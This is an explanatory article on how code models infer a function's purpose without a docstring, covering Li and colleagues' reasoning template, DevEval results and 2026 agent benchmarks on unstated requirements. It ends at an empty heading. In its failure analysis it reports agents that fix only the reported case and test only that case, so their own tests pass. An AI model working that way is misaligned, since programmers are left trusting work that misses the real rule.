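# Inferring what a programmer wants from the surrounding code, and offering several candidate specifications to choose from

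## What is missing when a programmer supplies only a signature and a file?

Code completion is a feature of programming editors that suggests the next piece of a program as a person types. It used to suggest a word or a line, but it can now suggest a whole function, a named block of code that takes some inputs and returns a result. The suggestions come from a code model, a language model that writes or completes code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early code model, Codex, trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Its descendants later powered the assistant GitHub Copilot.

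A function begins with its signature, the line that gives its name, its arguments (the inputs) and often their types. Under the signature there may be a docstring, a short description in ordinary language of what the function does, takes and returns. The body follows and contains the instructions that do the work. A docstring is one kind of specification, a statement of what a program should do but not how.

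Chen and colleagues gave Codex a function's signature and docstring and had it write the body. They scored the result with unit tests, which call the function on fixed inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a body counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems for which the first generated body is correct.

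"First" matters because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. At every step it assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software draws one. Repeating the whole process gives several samples. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ: near zero the likeliest fragment almost always wins, while higher values give unlikely fragments more of a chance. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. With a hundred samples per problem, at least one was right for 70.2%. For one smaller version the best temperature was 0.2 when only one attempt counted and 0.8 when a hundred did, since a hundred near-copies of one program are little better than one. If *n* samples contain *c* correct ones, Chen and colleagues estimate the chance that a random handful of *k* includes a correct program as

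$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. With three correct programs among ten, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is already about 92%.

HumanEval supplies a docstring with each problem, but working programmers often don't write one. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) reports that 51.5% of 823,958 Python functions in public NASA repositories have a docstring (a repository is a project's store of code and its history). *ReCUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) examined 366 central files from 20 popular repositories, all created after January 2025, and found that 54.5% of the files had no documentation and another 27.5% had only one-line descriptions.

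### The task, and a wrong program that runs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Coding Intent is Secretly in the Context*, study the case where the docstring is absent. With most of their symbols spelled out as words, the task is:

$$\widehat{\text{body}} = M(\text{file name},\ \text{code above},\ \text{signature})$$

Here *M* is the code model. The file is the one the programmer has open, and "code above" means everything in it before the function to be completed. The hat over "body" marks it as a guess at the body the programmer wants. The three items in the brackets are the code context, which is all the model receives. The brackets leave out code further down the file, the project's other files and any description of the function's purpose. The model therefore has to infer in a single step both what the function is for and how to write it. A docstring would mostly settle what the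 function is for.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function called `serialize_data`. The file imports two standard Python libraries, one for JSON and one for XML, which are competing text formats for exchanging data. It also defines a constant, `LEGACY_FORMAT_VERSION`, with the value "v1", and a small helper function that adds this value to a record. The signature, `serialize_data(record: dict) -> str`, specifies that the function takes a `dict` (Python's table of named values) and returns a `str` (a piece of text). Serializing data means turning it into text that can be stored or sent, but the signature does not specify what text to produce.

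Without a docstring, the model wrote a single line that hands the record to the JSON library. The true docstring describes an XML string for old "v1" clients, and with that in front of it the model built XML. For a record holding an id and a name, the two bodies return:

```
JSON body:  {"id": "7", "name": "Ada"}
XML body:   <record><id>7</id><name>Ada</name></record>
```

Both bodies accept a `dict` and return a `str`, so both match the signature. Python raises no error on an ordinary record like this one, and a type checker would pass either version. The failure comes later, in another program, when an old client that expects XML receives a curly bracket. A wrong reading (a mistaken interpretation of what the programmer wants) is nastier than a plain bug because the code does something sensible but unwanted.

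A unit test that checked the output format would catch the mistake, if one existed. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, found no automated tests in 73.7% of 4,687 industrial repositories. That share may differ elsewhere, because the figure comes from a data vendor that recruited many of the firms through its own business contacts. It also records only whether test files exist, not how much they cover. Even so, the finding makes it risky to assume that tests will expose a misread function.

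The clue in the example is also weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They take the "v1" tag to imply XML, but nothing in the visible code connects the two, and the code above the function uses neither of the two imported libraries. An attentive reader would notice the word "legacy" and the XML import, and lean towards XML without being sure. The request is underspecified because it fits two behaviours that the programmer would not treat as equivalent.

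### What the missing description cost

Li and colleagues measured the problem with *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,874 functions from 117 real software repositories, each with unit tests. The original code comments were often too vague to serve as requirements, so 13 developers wrote new descriptions by hand, which took about 674 person-hours. These descriptions, called reference docstrings, stand in for the programmer's real intent. Li and colleagues had three models complete functions from the file alone and then again with the reference docstring added.

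| Model | pass@1 without docstring | pass@1 with reference docstring | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.51% | 32.29% | 14.8 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 21.29% | 34.27% | 13.0 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 29.56% | 42.62% | 13.1 | 44% |

These figures measure the gap for models from 2023 and 2024. The absolute gain from adding a description hardly changes as the models get stronger. GPT-4o wrote better code than CodeLlama-7B with and without the description, but it lost nearly as many points when the description was removed. The relative gain shrinks because stronger models start from a higher baseline, so it is weak evidence that they were already inferring intent.

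The table is an imperfect measure of missing intent for two reasons. Every model failed more than half the tasks even with the reference docstring, so much of the difficulty lies in writing the code rather than in knowing what to write. The reference docstrings are also better than what a busy programmer is likely to type, and Li and colleagues concede that real instructions frequently leave out key details. The gain from the reference docstrings is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a hurried one-line comment would bring.

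The file matters at least as much as the description. DevEval reports that GPT-4 reached 17.40% pass@1 when given the description and signature but none of the surrounding code. Adding the code above the function raised the score to 47.44%, and adding the code below as well raised it to 53.04%. Much of that gain probably comes from seeing which helper functions exist and what they are called, since 73% of functions in real projects rely on other code from the same project. A description can specify that a record must be output as XML, but it usually won't include the fact that the project already has a function for cleaning the values first.

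Not every study finds that docstrings help much. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), which tested models on whole classes (bundles of related functions) from real projects, reports an average benefit of only 1.25%. The content of the docstrings may partly explain this. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, found that a description which restates readable code adds nothing, even for a real file of 423 lines, because the model can read the logic directly. A docstring helps when it adds information that the code does not show. DevEval's descriptions replace a function body that the model cannot see, which is close to the most favourable case for a docstring.

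A clear statement of what the program must do also helped newer models, though the closest evidence comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected programs that had already failed their tests and had six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, revise each one once. The models received a written specification of the required behaviour for some revisions but not others. The specification raised the share of hidden tests passed for every model, by 0.06 to 0.14 on short functions and by 0.05 to 0.10 on repairs inside large projects, while irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. These numbers cannot be compared with the DevEval table, because the tasks already came with an ordinary description and the experiment measured the share of tests passed. Lyu and colleagues also switched off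 hidden reasoning for all the models, which probably understates what the strongest can work out unaided.

The same holds for coding agents, which are code models that open files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewrote bug reports to leave out particular kinds of information, such as the error message, the expected behaviour, the steps that trigger the bug or hints about how to fix it. One agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

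### Three causes of a wrong reading

If a model returns JSON when the programmer wanted XML, the error may have any of three causes, and each needs a different fix.

The model may have missed a clue that was in the file. Li and colleagues diagnose `serialize_data` this way, and their method addresses this case most directly, by making the model read more carefully. They trained models to follow a reasoning template, working through names and earlier code before writing anything. The models then recovered part of the lost performance from exactly the same input, which could hardly have happened if the files had held no usable clues.

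The clue may also lie elsewhere in the project. For example, the output of `serialize_data` may go to an XML parser in another file, but the formula above excludes that file. DevEval reports that in 500 real projects, about 30% of the links from a function to other project code lead to a different file. A link is not necessarily a clue to the function's purpose, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much lies out of view.

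Supplying more code from the project helps less than one might hope. When Li and colleagues added code retrieved from other files to plain completion without a docstring, CodeLlama-7B improved from 17.51% to 18.00% and DeepSeek-Coder from 21.29% to 21.97%. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that retrieved project code added little or nothing to a repair. Retrieval usually picks out code that resembles the code at hand, but the file with the needed information may look quite different.

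Which code the model looks at seems to matter more than how much. Hong and colleagues removed the function bodies from a file, left the signatures and any docstrings, and had models rebuild the file with the surrounding project in view. GPT-5 passed every test for only 37.57% of the files, though one mistake anywhere in a file counts as failure, and some failures will be plain coding errors. The smaller GPT-5 Mini, working as an agent, rose from 31.22% to 38.78% once it had tools that pointed it to the callers, the places in the project that use the missing code and show what a function's results are for.

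The remaining possibility is that the answer exists only in the programmer's head. Arman and Molybog built a small example of this around access control, the part of a program that decides who may do what. The existing code obeys the first matching rule in a list, but the intended policy gives rules priorities and lets a "deny" beat an "allow" when two rules tie. The code contains no sign of this policy. They asked a deliberately weak model to add a function that applies it, and the model failed on all three attempts. Given a written description of the policy, it succeeded on all three, and two other hand-made codebases gave the same result. Nine attempts per condition is a tiny sample, but the argument doesn't depend on the sample size, because the policy is a decision somebody made, and a model can only guess at it or get it from that person. One way to get it is to show the programmer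 a few candidate descriptions to choose from, which Li and colleagues also build into their system.

It is harder to say how often each cause operates in practice. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. Of the useful requirements that users added after their first instruction, 52% could have been inferred from the project, leaving roughly half for the user to supply. The 52% includes both requirements with clues in plain sight and requirements with clues several files away. The line between them depends on the tool, since an agent that can open any file can also read a caller in another folder. But if only the programmer knows the access-control policy, the agent can't learn it by reading more files.

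It is hard to tell what information was missing for `serialize_data`, because the JSON body would look the same in three different cases. If "legacy" and an unused XML import are enough to infer the format, the model missed a clue it had. The evidence that "v1" means XML may instead be in the client's code. Or the old clients may belong to another company and nobody wrote their format down, in which case only the programmer knows it.

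## How can a model work out a function's purpose from the code around it?

A code model writes from left to right and doesn't go back. Once its first line passes a record to a JSON library, the function will return JSON, regardless of what the rest of the file suggested. Li and colleagues therefore make the model state the function's purpose before writing its body. The model does this by filling in a fixed reasoning template, which they trained three models to do well.

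### From names to docstring to code

The template starts with the file name, the function's name and its signature, which Li and colleagues call lexical cues. These are usually enough to identify the general kind of task.

The model next uses semantic cues in the code above the function. It identifies what the file already provides, such as imports, constants and helper functions, and then what is still missing, because programmers tend to write a function to fill a gap. If a file already has a `load_settings` function that reads JSON, an empty `save_settings` almost certainly has to write JSON.

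The last step combines the clues into a docstring. It has a one-sentence summary, one to three lines on the main operations, and a short description of each argument and of the returned value. Li and colleagues kept every reasoning step under 20 words. For `serialize_data`, a trace (the written-out reasoning) in this style could read:

```
Names and types:  Turns one record, a dict, into text.
Earlier code:     JSON and XML imported; a helper tags records as "v1".
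Still missing:    Nothing yet turns a record into text for "v1" clients.
Synthesis:        Return the record in the legacy format, probably XML.
```

From there the model would write the docstring and then the body, with `ET` as the short name of the XML library:

```
"""Convert a record to XML text for legacy "v1" clients.

Writes each field as an element inside a <record> element.

record: the named values to convert
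returns: the XML text
"""
root = ET.Element("record")
for key, value in record.items():
    ET.SubElement(root, key).text = str(value)
return ET.tostring(root, encoding="unicode")
```

The synthesis is the least reliable step, where XML is still a guess. The template makes the model go through the evidence it already has, without adding any, and put its guess into a sentence that a programmer can check faster than a finished function body.

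### Forty thousand worked examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Public code contains many functions and some docstrings, but rarely the reasoning that leads from a file to a function's purpose, so Li and colleagues had to produce that reasoning themselves. They sampled 43,000 functions across a range of subjects from popular Python repositories created before 2024, then filtered them down to 40,000. Their criteria favoured functions of under 80 lines with 20 to 800 lines of code above them. They excluded test code, placeholders and automatically generated files.

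They wrote the reasoning and the docstring by hand for 50 functions (15 in the first version of the study), and GPT-4o annotated the rest. For each remaining function, they showed GPT-4o two of the handwritten examples, then the function and its file, and asked for reasoning and a docstring in the same form. A second model checked the annotations.

A finished training example consists of the code context, the reasoning, the docstring and the body, in that order, with special markers between the parts. Training lowers the following quantity, called the loss:

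$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid \text{context},\ y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the *t*-th fragment of the text that follows the context. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the fragment that comes next in the example. Fragments of the context don't count toward the loss, so the model learns to continue from a file rather than reproduce it. Because the reasoning comes first in every example, the model also learns to write it first.

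Li and colleagues adjusted all the weights (the numbers that training can change) of CodeLlama-7B. For CodeLlama-13B and the 32-billion-weight DeepSeek-Coder, they used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves most of the original ones unchanged.

Some choices in this procedure limit what the models can learn. Training cut each example to 4,096 text fragments by dropping the earliest code. Imports are usually at the top of a Python file, so in a long file the XML import that helps explain `serialize_data` would be among the first lines dropped. Every example also ends in exactly one docstring, so the models never practised recognising a file with too few clues, and they will give a single reading even when the clues support two.

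### Reasoning towards a known answer

GPT-4o had access to the finished function body while it wrote each trace. This made the docstrings more accurate, since they describe existing code. But the reasoning in the traces leads up to an answer GPT-4o already had, whereas the trained model has to find the answer itself.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this technique in *STaR* before it was applied to code, and called it rationalization. One of their questions was where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the model got it wrong, they gave it the correct option, "grocery cart", as a hint, and it wrote reasoning that led to that answer. They kept the reasoning only if it reached the correct answer, then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had reasoned unaided. The model received a hint only after failing without one. In Li and colleagues' data, by contrast, the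 annotator always had the answer.

Training on such traces can make a model perform worse. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, fine-tuned several models on general questions with traces that another model had written while seeing the answers. After this training, the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Part of the drop is probably because the training questions included little mathematics at that level. With traces that depended less on the answer, the score after training was still only 44.2%.

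Peng and colleagues also tried telling the annotating model not to give the answer away. The answer then appeared slightly less in the wording, but it influenced the writing more. They measured that influence by how much more confidently a model predicted each next fragment when it could see the answer, and on their scale it rose from 47.5 to 52.5. It fell to 33.3 when the annotator first wrote an abstract outline of the steps, such as "plan" or "infer", and then filled it in. Li and colleagues' template also fixes the order of the steps in advance, which may help a little, but nothing in it stops the answer from leaking into the content of each step.

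An annotator who can see that the body of `serialize_data` builds XML will leak that knowledge into the trace by writing that "v1" implies XML, as if the surrounding code were enough to show this. A model trained on thousands of such traces may learn which clues tend to be important, but it may also learn to sound certain where an honest reader of the file would be unsure.

Peng and colleagues' result may only partly carry over. Qwen3-8B already reasoned well on its own, so the new traces could damage that habit, while CodeLlama had no comparable habit to damage. A direct test would train a second model only on traces that were written without seeing the function body and whose code passed the tests, then compare the two models.

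Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the better ones. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) applies it to completions that draw on several files of a project. The paper argues that fixed correct answers can give an unsteady training signal when they differ too much from what the model would write itself, and it reports better results than ordinary fine-tuning.

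### What the training gained

Li and colleagues tested their models on 1,211 of the 1,825 functions in DevEval, keeping those whose original bodies passed their tests on the researchers' machines. Each untrained model either wrote the body directly or wrote a docstring first and then the body. The trained version wrote its reasoning, the docstring and the body in one go.

| Model | Direct completion | Docstring first, untrained | Trained to reason |
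|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.51% | 17.56% | 26.34% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 18.99% | 19.32% | 27.81% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 21.29% | 20.97% | 29.48% |

Training raised the models' pass@1 by between 8 and 9 points. CodeLlama-7B completed about 107 more of the 1,211 functions correctly, and the smallest trained model outperformed the largest untrained one. Giving CodeLlama-7B the reference docstring had raised its score by 14.8 points, so training recovered about 60% of the performance lost when the description was missing.

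Merely asking for a docstring did almost nothing. For CodeLlama-7B the difference amounts to a single function, and DeepSeek-Coder got slightly worse. A little probability theory makes this less surprising. If *d* stands for a possible docstring, the chance of a given body is

$$P(\text{body} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{body} \mid d, \text{context})$$

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to JSON and 10% to XML. If it writes a docstring first, it will describe JSON nine times out of ten, and the code will follow that description. The model will still write an XML body only 10% of the time. Writing the guess down makes no difference unless something also changes the probability of guessing right, which is the first factor inside the sum. A real model's guesses may not be this consistent with each other, but the scores suggest that they nearly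 were. The extra step can even hurt, because a vague or mistaken docstring can mislead the model as it writes the code.

Training changes that first factor, but we can't tell from the table which part of the training was responsible. The models had also seen 40,000 new functions and 40,000 clean docstrings, and either could have helped without any reasoning. To separate the effects, Li and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B four times on different versions of the data.

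| What the training examples reasoned about | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (docstring and body only) | 19.74% |
| Names and types | 23.86% |
| Earlier code | 25.10% |
| Both | 26.34% |

Fine-tuning without reasoning adds 2.2 points over direct completion, and reasoning adds another 6.6, about three quarters of the total gain. This is the study's best evidence that the reasoning itself matters, because all four versions share the same training settings.

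The two kinds of clue seem to mostly overlap, although Li and colleagues describe them as complementary. Reasoning about names alone added 4.1 points and reasoning about earlier code alone added 5.4, which would make 9.5 if the two were independent, but together they added only 6.6. This makes sense because a well-chosen function name and the code around it often point to the same purpose. Once the model reasoned about earlier code, adding the names brought only 1.2 points, or 15 functions, which could be due to chance.

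Li and colleagues also measured how similar each generated docstring was to its reference, by converting both into lists of numbers that represent meaning and comparing the lists. Untrained CodeLlama-7B scored 63.2 out of 100. Fine-tuning without reasoning raised the score to 71.3, and adding the full reasoning raised it to 74.1. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without reasoning, the reverse of the pattern for pass@1. A docstring probably scores higher for having the usual layout and vocabulary as well as for being right. One that says "JSON" where the reference says "XML" would still score as very similar.

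### Newer files and retrieved code

DevEval's code was public by November 2023, so the models' original training data may include some of it. As a check, Li and colleagues used 773 Python functions from the ComplexCodeEval benchmark, all from files created after 2024. They had no tests for these functions, so they used CodeBLEU, which scores how closely a program resembles the reference in wording and structure.

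The trained models again did best. CodeLlama-7B rose from 29.2 to 32.8 and DeepSeek-Coder from 32.2 to 37.6. Asking untrained models to write a docstring before the function body lowered the score for all three. CodeLlama-7B gained less than half as much as it had in CodeBLEU on DevEval, while DeepSeek-Coder gained about the same on both. Memorized code can't explain the whole effect, but it may have inflated CodeLlama-7B's gain on DevEval. These scores measure resemblance to the reference code, which is a weak proxy for correctness because a function body can look much like the reference and still fail.

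Reasoning still helped when Li and colleagues added code retrieved from other files in the project. With retrieval, trained CodeLlama-7B scored 27.83% on DevEval, compared with 18.00% for direct completion. The retrieved code itself contributed little, as with the untrained models. It raised the scores of the two trained CodeLlama models by 1.5 and 0.9 points and lowered DeepSeek-Coder's by 0.4.

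A system can also choose that code by following links within the codebase instead of by similarity, and the choice can affect results when a written requirement is available. *Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds the files where the task probably belongs, then follows imports, callers and configuration settings from there. With the same model (DeepSeek-V3.2) and the same limit on text, it reached 59.89% on DevEval, against 49.64% for retrieval by similarity. Without the step that follows these links, it scored 38.36%.

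Hong and colleagues found that on fairly hard file-rebuilding tasks, agents that opened more of the calling files also passed more tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 for both models they examined. There was no clear relation over all tasks, so callers seem to help mainly when the file itself doesn't make the purpose plain.

### The cost in time, and docstrings for larger models

Reasoning takes longer because the model writes more. On one data-centre GPU, CodeLlama-7B took an average of 0.61 seconds per function when it completed the code directly, 1.05 seconds when it wrote a docstring first, and 1.44 seconds when it also wrote out its reasoning. Its average output grew from 142 tokens to 264 and then 385.

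Li and colleagues call the added delay minimal, which is fair compared with the docstring-first method, but the wait is more than twice as long as with direct completion. That will hardly bother someone who has asked for a whole function, but it might bother someone who expects suggestions to keep up with their typing. Using the extra time for reasoning improves results more than using it to run a bigger model. CodeLlama-13B with a docstring first took 1.37 seconds, about as long as the reasoning 7B model, but solved 19.32% of the tasks, while the 7B model solved 26.34%.

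The docstring is ordinary text, so one model can write it and another can write the code. Li and colleagues had the trained CodeLlama-7B supply docstrings to three larger models. They also tried prompting the larger models with the template, without training them.

| Model writing the code | Direct completion | Template as a prompt | Docstring from trained CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.56% | 33.77% | 34.66% |
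| o3-mini | 30.88% | 33.28% | 35.66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.12% | 35.92% | 36.66% |

The borrowed docstrings improved on direct completion by 4.5 to 5.1 points. The template alone accounted for most of that gain, an average of 3.5 points, and required only a longer prompt. A team that already uses a strong model could therefore get much of the benefit without fine-tuning.

The table includes o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before it answers. Without instructions on what to reason about, it did only slightly better than GPT-4o, and it still improved when given them. Its general reasoning ability evidently didn't lead it to reason enough about the function's purpose.

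It is more surprising that a 7-billion-weight model would help GPT-4o, which wrote the model's training traces. GPT-4o scores only 0.9 points higher with the model's help than when it uses the template itself, a difference of about 11 functions, and on CodeBLEU it scores higher using the template itself. If the advantage is real, hindsight may explain it. GPT-4o could see the finished function bodies when it wrote the traces, and 40,000 of these traces could teach a small model which clues usually matter. Writing traces with the finished bodies in view also risks making the small model overconfident.

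### Other kinds of code and stronger models

The template uses the same questions for every function. Li and colleagues expect it to fit some code badly, such as functions that run several operations at once or deal directly with the operating system, where the purpose may depend on timing or hardware. The template also makes no special use of informal comments and half-written descriptions, which are common in working files and may be the best clue available.

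The training functions are all in Python. The first version of the study also tested only on Python, and the revised version adds tests on Java. Languages that require a type for every argument give the lexical step more information, so the relative importance of names and earlier code could be different in those languages.

DevEval makes this kind of inference relatively easy. Its developers extracted 590,365 functions from 500 popular Python packages and kept the 3,764 for which they could run existing tests, before narrowing the set further. Functions with working tests in widely used packages probably have clearer names and tidier surrounding code than most functions inside companies. A model that relies on those clues to infer purpose should do worse where names are unclear and the surrounding code is messy.

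Newer models also score higher than all the models in these experiments. Pan and colleagues report 58.90% on DevEval for GPT-5 working as a simple agent, and up to 66.25% for the smaller GPT-5-mini with their context system. Those tasks came with a written requirement, so the scores reflect better coding and use of the project more than better guesses about what the programmer wants.

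## How well do the coding agents of 2026 recover requirements nobody stated?

The models in Li and colleagues' experiments read one file and wrote one function. A coding agent in 2026 can open every file in a project, read its logs and run the program. If agents could work out everything a programmer wanted, there would be little reason to offer candidate specifications. The most direct test so far of whether they can is TiGanEval, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in October 2026.

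### A retry that charges customers twice

Liu and colleagues use the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", assuming that payments that timed out did not go through. The shop's request logs show that they usually did, and only the reply was lost. If the agent follows the request literally, it will charge those customers again, and the owner will find out afterwards. If it reads the logs first, it can make the module check whether an order is already paid before retrying.

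The stated requirements are the ones in the instruction, which here asks for a second attempt after a timeout. The true requirements are everything the finished work must do, including charging each order exactly once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, which starts from the instruction and can improve as the agent reads files and runs experiments. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if its work meets all the true requirements even though the instruction states only some of them.

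The shop owner has a mistaken belief about the shop, whereas the programmer in the `serialize_data` case knew the format and didn't write it down. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that when a request rests on a doubtful assumption, the agent may act once it has checked the assumption, the user has settled it, or the agent has disclosed the doubt while the action can still be undone.

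### How much is there to infer?

In the 100 real sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. They estimate that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions just before the user raised them, counting inferences from errors and results earlier in the session. Sessions averaged 17 user messages, so this figure doesn't measure how much an agent could have inferred at the start.

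The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to logging. These developers are early adopters, and the most common type among them was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent in detail. Less attentive users might never notice some of the requirements these developers added.

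Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a stricter count in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. Their 61 tasks reveal a feature's requirements one request at a time. For each of the 147 later requirements, they judged what an agent could have known beforehand, then checked whether 12 models had already built it.

| What was clear before the request | Requirements | Already built when checked |
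|---|---|---|
| The direction and the exact behaviour | 16 | 44 of 179 (25%) |
| The direction, but several behaviours were plausible | 25 | 5 of 291 (2%) |
| Neither, because it needed new information | 85 | 1 of 956 (0.1%) |

The first two rows include only requirements that an agent could build early at limited risk, and 21 requirements fit none of the rows. GPT-6 Astra, which completed the most tasks overall, had built 5 of the 15 first-row requirements it could have anticipated. Waiting is sometimes right, because many users don't want features they didn't ask for. The later requests were also planned for the benchmark, starting from public feature requests, so the proportions may differ in ordinary work. Still, it is much easier to foresee that a user will want something in a certain area than to foresee exactly what. Only 11% of the later requirements were clear enough to build without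 asking, far below 52%.

### Five requirements, all discoverable

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as analysing measurements from devices. Each has five true requirements that a program can check. The first instruction covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%, so it covers about 14% of all the requirements. The agent can read and edit files, replay past runs, try experiments and question a simulated owner, played by GPT-5.6-Terra. It may submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the owner describes one visible consequence, such as a double charge, and asks for a change.

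A benchmark like this is fair only if the agent can infer the answers. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, audited a benchmark with 98 graded tasks and found that 25 contained a test that depended on a name or file path the agent could not have inferred. For TiGanEval, human reviewers checked that the project held enough evidence to settle each requirement and that no file stated it outright.

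Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the full condition, the instruction states all five requirements. In the partial condition, the agent gets the owner's incomplete instruction and a prompt to treat it as evidence about the project. In the literal condition, the agent gets the same instruction but is told to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification. The table gives results for the first submission. "Score" is the share of requirements met, and "success" is the share of tasks with all five met.

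| Model | Score, literal | Score, partial | Score, full | Success, partial | Success, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 28.1% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 4.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.9% | 41.6% | 84.1% | 3.1% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3% | 66.3% | 94.4% | 25.0% | 81.3% |
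| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 30.6% | 55.3% | 94.4% | 18.8% | 82.8% |

With the partial instruction, success fell by 53 to 67 points. That makes the agents look worse at inference than they are, because one missed requirement fails the whole task:

$$\text{success} = r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3 \times r_4 \times r_5$$

Each *r* is 1 if the agent met that requirement and 0 if not. If an agent met each requirement independently 90% of the time, it would succeed on 59% of tasks, and at 60% it would succeed on 8%. The drop in score was 23 to 43 points. Even if the agents met every stated requirement, they must have met between about 32% and 64% of the unstated ones. Liu and colleagues describe outcome alignment as "broadly missing", which is fair for whole tasks but too harsh for single requirements.

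Agents scored 16 to 34 points higher in the partial condition than in the literal one. The literal prompt forbids the agent to infer further requirements from the project's documents or records, even when doing so would improve the result, so the gap doesn't measure the gain from adding a helpful sentence to an ordinary prompt. An agent with no instruction either way would probably score somewhere between the two.

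The way Liu and colleagues built the tasks also contributed to the size of the drop. The starting code often implements the owner's mistaken idea, and they checked that agents did better on each task with full instructions than with partial ones. The benchmark therefore measures how agents cope with large gaps in their instructions, not how common such gaps are. Scores for human programmers on the same tasks would make the results easier to judge.

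The software tasks were much easier than the research tasks. MiMo-v2.6-Pro succeeded on 40% of the 40 software tasks at its first submission and 82.5% by its fourth, compared with 95% when it had the full instruction. Missing an unstated software requirement usually causes a visible problem when the agent runs the program, whereas the agent has to work out a research requirement, such as one about a missing control, from the records.

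Liu and colleagues tested no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* provides indirect evidence about one newer model, Fable 5.1. In this benchmark, agents receive realistic instructions and are expected to write code that follows the project's conventions. Fable 5.1 solved 57.9% of the tasks by the basic measure but only 34.7% by a stricter one called "tasteful". Outside programming, *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on requests such as deleting old documents, where the user expects the agent to keep files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios, but the test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

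### Evidence in hand, wrong conclusion

In tests by Liu and colleagues, making agents plan before editing code didn't reliably improve their scores. In this plan mode, the agent could read, experiment and question the owner, but couldn't edit until it had written a plan. GPT-5.6-Luna's score rose by 4.3 points, little more than the variation between repeated runs, and its success rate didn't change. Kimi-K3's score fell by 13.5 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 11.3. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then carried out a plan that covered only part of the job.

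To see what went wrong more generally, Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs in the partial condition and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent used its own rule in place of one the project documents | 25% |
| The agent's own replay printed the violation, but it never fixed it | 21% |
| The agent fixed the reported case and missed the rule behind it | 11% |
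| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10% |
| The agent never ran the decisive check | 5% |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4% |
| The agent got stuck, for example by repeating the same call | 24% |

The sample includes four small models, which account for 14 of the 24 runs that got stuck. For the rest, failing to look was rarely the cause. In one task, the owner reports that a connection stayed open after a response ended. The underlying rule is that the program must close the connection exactly once, whether the response finishes, fails or is abandoned halfway. Some agents fix only the reported case and test only that case, so their own tests pass.

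An agent may also miss less obvious evidence. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moving an old system to new code kept the rules written as explicit checks but dropped a rule in an optional setting that removed energy from a list of consumption types.

Other failures have little to do with missing information. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) attributes all four near misses it examined to a lack of implementation skill, since no extra fact about the project would have helped. In one, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code renewed it only after a request had failed. These could also be two reasonable designs, and a programmer who saw descriptions of both might have picked the right one.

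### Could the agent have known?

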